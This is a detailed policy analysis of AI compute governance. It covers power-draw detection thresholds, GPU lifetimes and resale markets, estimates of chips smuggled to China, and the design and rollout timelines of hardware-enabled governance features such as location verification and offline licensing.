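| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 16-bit | 73 MW | 47 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 8-bit | 37 MW | 11 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 12 million TPP | 1.3 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.01 MW |

When the H100 was the best chip, the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations happened to match the Texas line closely. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days with 16-bit numbers took a site of almost 75 megawatts. With Rubin, the same run needs a medium-sized site, and a developer that can train with 8-bit numbers needs a site smaller than any ERCOT is asking about. By the late 2030s, the run might need no more power than a large office building.

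The compute threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access was always too small to detect from electricity use on the grid. It is 12 million TPP, which takes only 86 Rubin GPUs, little more than one rack. A site just under the Texas cutoff of 75 megawatts could hold about 17,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 200 times the threshold. To find restricted customers through their electricity use, a regulator would have to examine every commercial building with a fair-sized power supply.

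Lowering the reporting threshold could help for a while, but it would have to fall by about 30% a year to keep up with annual efficiency gains of 40%. A threshold of 25 megawatts would be down to about 0.9 megawatts after ten years, and more ordinary businesses would exceed it every year.

Power monitoring can still find frontier developers despite efficiency gains, unless they split their work between sites. Since August 2024 the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, far faster than chips have become more efficient. New Carlisle's computing equipment and cooling need about 1,240 megawatts, using Epoch AI's usual allowance for sites run by companies like Amazon. Seventeen sites could share that load and each stay below the Texas threshold.

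## How long do AI chips last, and what happens to them afterwards?

Export licences apply when someone sells or moves a chip. The chip keeps working after that, possibly for ten years or more, and its first owner may resell it. So far, most chips that have reached China in breach of US rules seem to have been new. But the stock of old chips is already large, and a tiny share of it would exceed the limits in current rules.

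A chip's lifetime can mean three things. Its physical lifetime ends when it breaks. Its economic lifetime ends when running it costs more than its output is worth. Its accounting lifetime is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its financial reports.

### How often chips fail

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error logs from 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, which is about seven minutes of downtime a day. Most of the logged errors need only a reset or a reboot, so error counts are a poor guide to how many chips failed permanently.

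Figures from large training clusters have the same problem. The table converts several of them into a yearly loss rate, as if every event had destroyed one GPU.

| Cluster | Reported events | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 992 A100s training Meta's OPT-175B | a restart every 14 hours | 63% |
| 100,000 GPUs (estimate) | a failure every 30 minutes | 18% |
| Meta's Llama 3 405B run | faults during training | about 9% |
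| 3,000 GPUs | a failure every 56.6 hours at best | 5% |
| An academic cluster | under 20% failed in six years | under 4% |

The OPT-175B and 3,000-GPU figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the 100,000-GPU estimate comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The Llama 3 rate comes from Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*. The academic cluster figure comes from an anonymous online comment that Goedecke cites, but it is the only row based on several years of failures.

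Restart counts overstate chip losses. If Meta's A100s had been failing at 63% a year, hardly any A100s would still be working, yet the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, as Goedecke notes. But Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in 2024 an unnamed Google architect put the service life of data-centre GPUs at only one to three years.

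If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after seven years and 39% after ten. At the academic cluster's failure rate, at least 69% would still work after ten years. Wear could raise the failure rate as chips age, but few accelerators are old enough to show whether it does.

Failures matter most to the owners of large clusters, because one faulty GPU can stop a whole training run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses 11 months of failure data from 24,000 of Meta's A100s to project how often jobs of different sizes will stop. Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. H100s had memory errors about three times as often as A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Ageing chips are better suited to running separate copies of a finished model, where a GPU failure affects only one server's work.

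Chips leave frontier training well before they break. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked in the top ten by training compute. For the five designs since Nvidia's 2017 V100 that had already dropped out of frontier training, the median was 3.9 years.

### When an old chip stops being worth running

An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep running it as long as its output is worth more than the electricity, space and upkeep. An eight-GPU A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware. With 14% more power for cooling and electricity at 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, each GPU costs about 9 cents an hour to power. If buildings cost $9 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and last 15 years, the space adds about 6 cents an hour. Microsoft used 15 years in its accounts until October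 2026, when it changed to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

The table compares old chips with new ones. Its last column is the cost of using 1,000 TPP of peak computing power for an hour. For new chips, this is the owner's full cost from the previous section. The third row assumes that a buyer pays $6,200 per GPU, servers included, and uses it for three years.

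| Chip | TPP | Cost per hour | Cost per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, already paid for | 4,992 | $0.15 | 3.0 cents |
| H100, already paid for | 15,840 | $0.23 | 1.4 cents |
| A100, bought used in 2026 | 4,992 | $0.39 | 7.7 cents |
| GB200, new | 40,000 | $1.84 | 4.6 cents |
| Rubin, new | 140,000 | $3.57 | 2.6 cents |

The costs for old chips leave out staff, repairs and interest. Even so, an A100 that is already paid for now costs slightly more per unit of arithmetic than a new Rubin GPU. A cloud company that can get Rubin GPUs and install them in the same space therefore has a reason to retire its A100s, but not yet its H100s.

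Memory bandwidth and the limits of older data centers keep A100s in use. Generating text depends on memory bandwidth, and by Nvidia's specifications the larger A100 has roughly a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth but only a twenty-eighth of its TPP. Per unit of bandwidth, the A100 costs less than half as much as Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports that older data halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140 and liquid cooling. An owner who cannot afford to rebuild an older hall may have no better use for it than running A100s. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

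Rubin's low cost doesn't matter to an actor who cannot buy new chips. With used A100s, that actor would pay about 1.7 times as much per unit of arithmetic as the owner of a GB200 does. If price-performance grows 30% a year, this is equivalent to a delay of two years, or about four years compared with Rubin. The actor would also need 28 times as many chips and roughly eight times as much electricity as with Rubin, which makes a large cluster of old chips easier to notice.

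### Is six years too long?

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over its accounting lifetime, so a longer lifetime raises reported profits in the early years. Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and other large technology companies made similar changes over the next few years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to National Law Review. Meta's change to 5.5 years cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief defended a six-year life for the company's servers and GPUs, saying that customers had already contracted many of the new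 GPUs for most of that time, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, criticised these depreciation periods in November 2025. He thinks the hardware becomes obsolete in two to three years, and he estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reports. In a memo to analysts, Nvidia replied that customers still used A100s from 2020 heavily and that four to six years was a reasonable period (summarised by Dubach).

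*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), makes a more detailed case against long lifetimes. It argues that a second-hand market can support them only if old chips find enough buyers, new chips do not flood the market and rents stay healthy, and it doubts all three. H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and A100s rented for $1.35, which CITP took to be little more than their running costs. The estimates above do not support that claim about A100s, since their electricity and building cost only about 15 cents an hour. Staff, networking and idle time add to this, but they would have to cost several times as much as the power and the building to bring the total close to $1.35.

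Rents then rose in 2026. The figures below mix different kinds of price, so only rows of the same kind are comparable.

| Date | H100, per hour | A100, per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | | one-year contract |
| Late 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | | one-year contract |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | | one-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | $1.35 | market index |
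| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | | one-year contract |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | | transactions |
| November 2026 | $3.92 | $1.94 | posted, on demand |

The contract ranges come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The same firm's composite index, which combines many kinds of rental, hardly moved between July 2025 and March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports advertised rates of $3.53 for the same week as its transaction price, so posted prices probably overstate what most customers pay. The November figures are Sarı's and include a median of $0.99 for the V100, a nine-year-old design.

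Companies with a stake in the answer say that older chips are holding their value. CoreWeave's chief executive said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing them off.

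The A100 was still earning money after six years, clearly outlasting Burry's estimate of two or three. This is weaker evidence about how long the H100 and Blackwell will last, because 2026 rents reflect a shortage. H100 contract prices fell by nearly half between 2023 and late 2025, and they could do so again once supply catches up. Who is right matters less for compute controls than for investors. If Burry is right, cloud companies will retire working chips sooner, and more of them will reach the second-hand market at low prices.

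### Who buys used chips?

Compute Exchange (2026), which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July, reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Its buyers include AI start-ups, cloud providers and other businesses, and most want H100s and A100s. In October, a dealer advertised 9,600 A100s on eBay, with servers and 300 racks, for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The cluster's TPP is about 48 million, four times the threshold in the November rule on remote access.

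Resale prices vary too much to show a clear market value. In April 2026, the reseller Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The marketplace Stoa's website, *The market behind AI hardware*, showed $9,490 for an A100 in August and $25,860 for an H100. The H100 price is about what Epoch AI estimates buyers paid for new ones in 2025, but some of Stoa's prices are only illustrative. Stoa, Standard Mobile Company and the eBay dealer all gain from making the market look active.

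In China, old chips have become more valuable. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that black-market prices of A100 servers tripled, to as much as $82,000. Chinese companies also rent these chips openly, and many of the chips arrived legally before the October 2022 rule. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reported an average A100 rent of 6.77 yuan (about a dollar) an hour in the Shanghai region in October.

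US export rules also apply to used chips. The licence limits depend on performance, so a six-year-old A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is still above the 4,800 limit. The Vanguard USA reports that the November rule covers re-exports and transfers as well as exports. But a sale between two American companies is not an export, and there seems to be no public register of who holds which chip. Compute Exchange tests the condition of GPUs and Stoa checks the identity of its traders, but their records are private. After two or three resales, the manufacturer may not know where a chip is, which was also the problem with supercomputers in the 1990s.

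### How many chips have reached China illegally?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among the listings that gave quantities, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400, which implies a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and combined them with press reports.

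Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, is the most detailed later estimate. It works out the total in two ways:

- **From the export side**, it adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounts these for doubtful allegations and then scales them up for undetected cases. Its central guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%.
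- **From the Chinese side**, it multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (a few hundred to 12,000). It then adds a margin for chips that don't pass through such sellers.

The median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side. Epoch AI combined the two, giving more weight to the export side.

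| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate. The most important number on the export side, the detection rate, is a guess that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

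Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September that the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That figure is at best a lower bound on total smuggling, since it covers a single route.

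Few of the cases have been through a court. In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China, in April and May 2025. In a smaller case, against the company Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. The second-largest item on Epoch AI's list comes from news reporting rather than a prosecution. Journalists could not account for about 50,000 GPUs at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Supermicro and Megaspeed together make up about 90% of the alleged total, so the export-side estimate depends heavily on what happened in those two cases.

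Old hardware makes up a small part of these figures. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%. Most of the rest were A100s, each with about a third of an H100's computing power. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the then-new Blackwell generation.

### How large is the leak?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the AI chips sold between 2022 and 2025 totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling is therefore about 3% of the world total, with a range of 1.5% to 8%. The central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

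Chips old enough for cloud companies to retire are also a small share of all compute, because sales have grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's spending data, chips sold in 2023 make up about 6% of the computing power sold from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI also reports that sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued, chips more than five years old would make up about 1% of all computing power ever sold. If growth slowed to 20% a year, they would make up about 40%.

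The leak looks much larger when measured against a fixed limit. The same spending data imply that buyers acquired about 4.3 million H100s and H200s from 2023 to 2025. If 1% of them reached one actor the rules are meant to exclude, that actor could do a 10²⁶-operation training run in 90 days. About one in 5,700 would be enough to reach the 12 million TPP threshold. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips already smuggled could support about fifteen of these 90-day runs at once if one owner had them all in one place with fast connections.

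At the loss rates above, between 650,000 and two million of those H100s and H200s would still work in 2045. They would matter little if price-performance grew 30% a year, because a new chip with an H100's computing power would then cost about $140, less than two months of electricity for the old one at today's prices. The fixed limit would have failed because anyone could buy the new chip instead. At 5% growth, the same computing power would cost about $9,800 new, and a working H100 would still be worth running.

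## How long would it take to build governance features into the chips in use?

Hardware-enabled governance features would let a regulator check or restrict a chip for as long as it works, not just when someone sells or moves it. If developers started work on the stronger features now, and the world kept buying computing power as fast as it has lately, chips with those features would provide nearly all compute in about five to eight years. If purchases slowed first, it could take more than twenty years. Simpler checks already run on existing chips, but only if the owner cooperates.

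### How the features would work

The most mature proposal is **location verification** by signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip can be at most 150 kilometres from a server for each millisecond it takes to reply. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, so it cannot be on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, from which a reply would take at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip may have a poor connection.

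The check fails if someone copies the key out of the chip, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

An **offline licence** is a signed permission to do a certain amount of computing. The chip counts down its allowance as it works, then slows or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The owner can load it from a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. In a version from the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. A design by Petrie scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt some essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take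 up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Licences can work even on a smuggled chip, because the regulator can refuse to renew them.

BIS once asked for comments on a **networking limit** that would keep a chip's data exchange with chips outside a fixed group below one gigabyte a second. That is a fiftieth of the speed of a 400-gigabit port between servers and too slow for ordinary training on a large cluster, but faster than the links Google used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without harming scientific computing.

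An **attested record** is a statement of what a chip has run, signed with the chip's key so that the owner cannot change it without detection. In Shavit's proposal, firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights during training and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. Inspectors later sample chips and check whether their fingerprints fit the training run that the developer declared. To do this, they repeat part of the training on a cluster that both sides trust, because cryptographic proofs that would avoid sharing the data are too slow at this scale.

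Counting operations would reveal less about the developer's work. Petrie and colleagues propose a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and erase its secrets if anyone broke the seal. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

### What shipping chips could do in late 2026

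Some of the groundwork for governance features is already built into chips in use. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. Before it starts, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can send a signed report of its state (attestation). It also has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links.

Nvidia built these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. They do not protect the GPU against an owner who attacks it physically, according to the RAND work that Ansari cites. The counters are for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. The H100 can also shield a job from the machine's operator, but only on one GPU at a time, so it cannot verify a training run on thousands of GPUs.

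The closest thing to a governance feature in use was software. In May, NVIDIA (2026) made Fleet Intelligence generally available, a monitoring service that customers install on their own servers. A small open-source program reads each GPU's temperature, power use and faults and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The service also helps locate chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers could show which country a chip was in.

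TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence software supports Blackwell, Rubin and the H100's generation, but offers cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. For millions of H100s and H200s, Nvidia therefore has to rely more heavily on what the customer's server reports.

Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a GPU off. Jacobs also thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling while operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since removed some of that choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in early November it began requiring enrolment from South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its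 chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers over 100,000 GPUs. That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia produced in 2026 alone. Nvidia has announced no timetable or penalties. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but US prosecutors allege that one smuggling network set up replica servers to fool inspectors. Requiring a signed response from each chip would have exposed the replicas.

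### What Congress was about to require

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a legal condition of export. The Senate bill, as US Congress published it on introduction, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a slower and more flexible version to the annual defence bill. Its deadlines run from the day the law takes effect:

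- 210 days for a report to Congress on the available mechanisms;
- 270 days for a proposed rule;
- one year for a final rule, using techniques that are already feasible;
- two years for a first assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated annually for three more years;
- up to two more years after an assessment to require them.

The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that an exporter might comply without changing the chip or its software. Periodic audits of the customer's site qualify, as do regular assurances from a trusted American operator that no chips are missing. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It exempts chips in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which would include gaming cards. However, it would let Commerce keep a record of the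 location and current user of every exported chip it covers, and no such record seems to exist today.

The act was close to becoming law by early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill already contained it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had cleared all three for the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The measures changed little in the final negotiations, according to Eastland's sources, though the deadlines could still differ from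 those in the June text.

The other two acts restrict sales and add nothing to chips. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a draft that would have made the ban permanent. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure site for tips. Rewards can start working within months and apply to chips of any age, which is their main advantage over features that need new chips.

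### How long each stage takes

How long a feature takes to build depends mostly on whether it needs new silicon. Location checks based on signal delay can run as software or firmware on chips that already have attestation. Resistance to physical attack, tamper-proof counters and Petrie's security blocks need new circuits or packaging.

In the main published estimate for new silicon, Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the feature to spread widely enough. They don't divide the development time into research, testing and design. Petrie and colleagues think that strong physical security alone could take several years. A feature that misses one chip generation has to wait for the next, and Nvidia's have come about two years apart (the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026).

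| Stage | Software on existing chips | New silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Research, security testing and chip design | about five months from Nvidia's first announcement to general release | 18 months to 4 years |
| Waiting for the next generation | none | up to 2 years |
| Legal mandate, from enactment | 1 year | up to 4 years after the first assessment cycle begins |
| Replacing the installed base | none, if owners install it | 3 years if total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15 years if it grows 20% |

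The five months don't include any work Nvidia did before the announcement. The legal stage can overlap with development, so it need not add to the total. If development began at the start of 2027 and every stage went quickly, new chips would have the feature from mid-2028, and older chips would fall to 6% of all compute by mid-2031. If every stage took the longest time in the table, older chips would reach that share around 2048. Chip companies might also wait for a legal requirement before doing the expensive work, which could add as much as four years.

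Software avoids almost all of this delay because old chips don't need to be replaced, but its coverage depends on whether owners install it. A cloud company that wants more GPUs from Nvidia has a good reason to install an update, but a buyer of smuggled H100s would want to avoid it, and neither Nvidia nor a regulator can easily force it onto a machine that stays offline. Software is therefore best at showing that honest customers still have their chips. It can also reveal that a customer's chips have stopped responding, but it can't stop the missing chips from working.

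### The replacement sum

Suppose that a new feature appears in every chip sold from some date onwards, that total compute grows by a factor g each year, and that nobody retires a chip. The old chips' compute stays the same while the total grows by a factor of gᵗ over t years, so the share without the feature is

share = g⁻ᵗ

The 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in October is growth in sales, but the formula uses growth in the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown somewhat faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and threefold in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow toward that rate, to about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, so 2.5 is a good approximation.

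| Growth in total compute | Share without the feature after 3 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 3% | 1% | 2.3 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6% | 3% | 3 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 30% | 20% | 6.8 years |
| 1.2-fold a year | 58% | 48% | 15 years |

The four years that Aarne and colleagues allow for deployment are therefore enough at today's growth rate, but far too few if growth is 20% a year. If 9% of the old chips broke each year, which probably overstates permanent losses, the 15 years needed at 20% growth would fall only to about ten.

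The world's compute cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year until the 2040s, since twenty years of that growth would multiply it by about 90 million. The growth rate when a feature first ships therefore matters as much as the time needed to develop it. A feature that ships before purchases slow down will soon be in nearly all compute, but if it ships afterward, unmodified chips would remain in use alongside it for a decade or more.

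The falling share can be misleading, because the absolute amount of old compute does not shrink with it. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and at the growth rates above they would have about 50 million by the end of 2026. If every chip sold after that had the feature, the older chips would make up only 6% of all compute three years later, but they would still be enough for more than a thousand simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

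Waiting three more years would also leave about 16 times as much compute without the feature if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, although that compute's share of the total would fall just as quickly afterwards. The share is what matters for a rule on frontier training, because a developer near the frontier needs a large part of the newest compute. The absolute amount matters much more for a fixed limit such as 12 million TPP, and no realistic replacement rate would make that amount small enough.

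### Which features are ready, and for how long they can be imposed

The most systematic assessment of readiness is Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy. It sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor the use of compute, verify claims about it, or enforce rules, and rates how close each is to working. Several mechanisms have more than one rating because a weak version is easier to build than a secure one.

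| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | working systems or prototypes exist | cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, site inspections |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Requires research and development | plausible, but no working prototype | on-chip counting of operations, proof of training, off-switches |
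| Speculative | a concept without a clear route to a product | networking limits on the chip, training runs that several governments must approve |

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not an expert survey. Secret work by chip companies or governments could be further ahead.

The mechanisms that a treaty between rival states would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and proving what a training run did, are among the least developed. Those that are ready mostly depend on a cooperative cloud company. For example, software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy on ordinary workloads, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research and not to pass laws that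 assume it has already succeeded.

Ansari also argues that time is short, because governments can impose features on nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies in allied countries make them. He or she estimates that this leverage will erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, as training spreads over slower links and China builds its own factories, and will last until about 2036 in the optimistic case. If development and deployment began in 2026 and took six to eight years, they would end between 2032 and 2034, leaving almost no margin.

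The argument is sound, but its dates are rough judgements, not model outputs. If Chinese production of advanced chips stays small into the late 2030s, the window could stay open longer. A feature that takes until 2034 would arrive too late if transformative AI came in 2030, but years early if it came in 2045. The danger with a long timeline is that governments postpone the work because it does not seem urgent, and begin only after independent suppliers have appeared. They would then have to persuade rival producers to include the same features, probably by treaty.

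### Does the hardware have to be tamper-proof?

No one has shown that a chip can resist every attack by an owner who has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that this is the wrong standard and considers three kinds of attacker separately.

Companies that want to avoid licences or reports would mostly look for flaws in software. Signed firmware and secure boot, which high-end chips already have, can deal with many of these flaws. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to work out its secret key, or disturb the voltage so that a licence check goes wrong. Tools for both are sold commercially. Ansari suspects that Petrie's tiny security blocks have too few transistors for good defences against such attacks.

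A state could cut into a chip and rewire its circuits with a focused beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A more serious danger is that a state could insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

On this view, a feature does enough if evading it costs companies and criminals more than complying, and if tampering by a state leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly sends inspectors to look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material, and it cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

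Tamper-evidence works only if someone can inspect the chip. It suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it would not deter tampering with a smuggled chip in a building that inspectors cannot enter. Regular location checks would partly fill this gap, because a chip that stops responding is a warning sign. The June text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department require a report when that happens. By then the chip may already have left the country, and only an expiring licence could limit its use.

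### Objections

Long timelines give attackers more time, as well as designers. A manufacturer can correct firmware after a sale, but the circuits of a chip sold in 2030 will be the same in 2045. If mathematicians or quantum computers broke the cryptography built into those circuits, the owner would have to replace the chip. Anyone who stole a regulator's signing key could issue licences to every chip that accepted it. Researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, which shows how hard this kind of security is. Designers can improve each generation, but that helps less when progress is slow, because owners then have little reason to replace older chips whose protection has failed.

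Customers might also buy from someone else. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the current bills with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He also points to Huawei's accelerator sales in China, which have risen sharply from about 300,000 in the first half of 2025. But controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so those sales are weak evidence of whether a buyer in Malaysia or France would reject a chip because it reports its location. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will give better evidence, though still limited, because buyers have few alternatives during a shortage.

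The June text addresses this risk by directing Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year. Commerce may waive the requirements if there are enough foreign chips without the features and other export powers cannot solve the problem. Over decades, this waiver could become the main way the features disappear, because once a rival produced enough good chips, American companies would have a strong argument for removing the features from their own.

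The last worry is that governments or hackers would misuse the features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is strongest for remote off-switches, because a stolen key or a hostile official could disable a country's data centres, and weaker for location checks, which reveal where a chip is but give nobody control over it. The centre also doubts that location checks would be reliable on a large scale.

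Importing countries have their own reason to object to off-switches, because the United States could use them as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Oppressive governments could also use registries and usage records to monitor researchers or shut out competitors of favoured companies. Nvidia's software and the June text both avoid off-switches, which makes them easier for buyers to accept but leaves smuggled chips fully usable.
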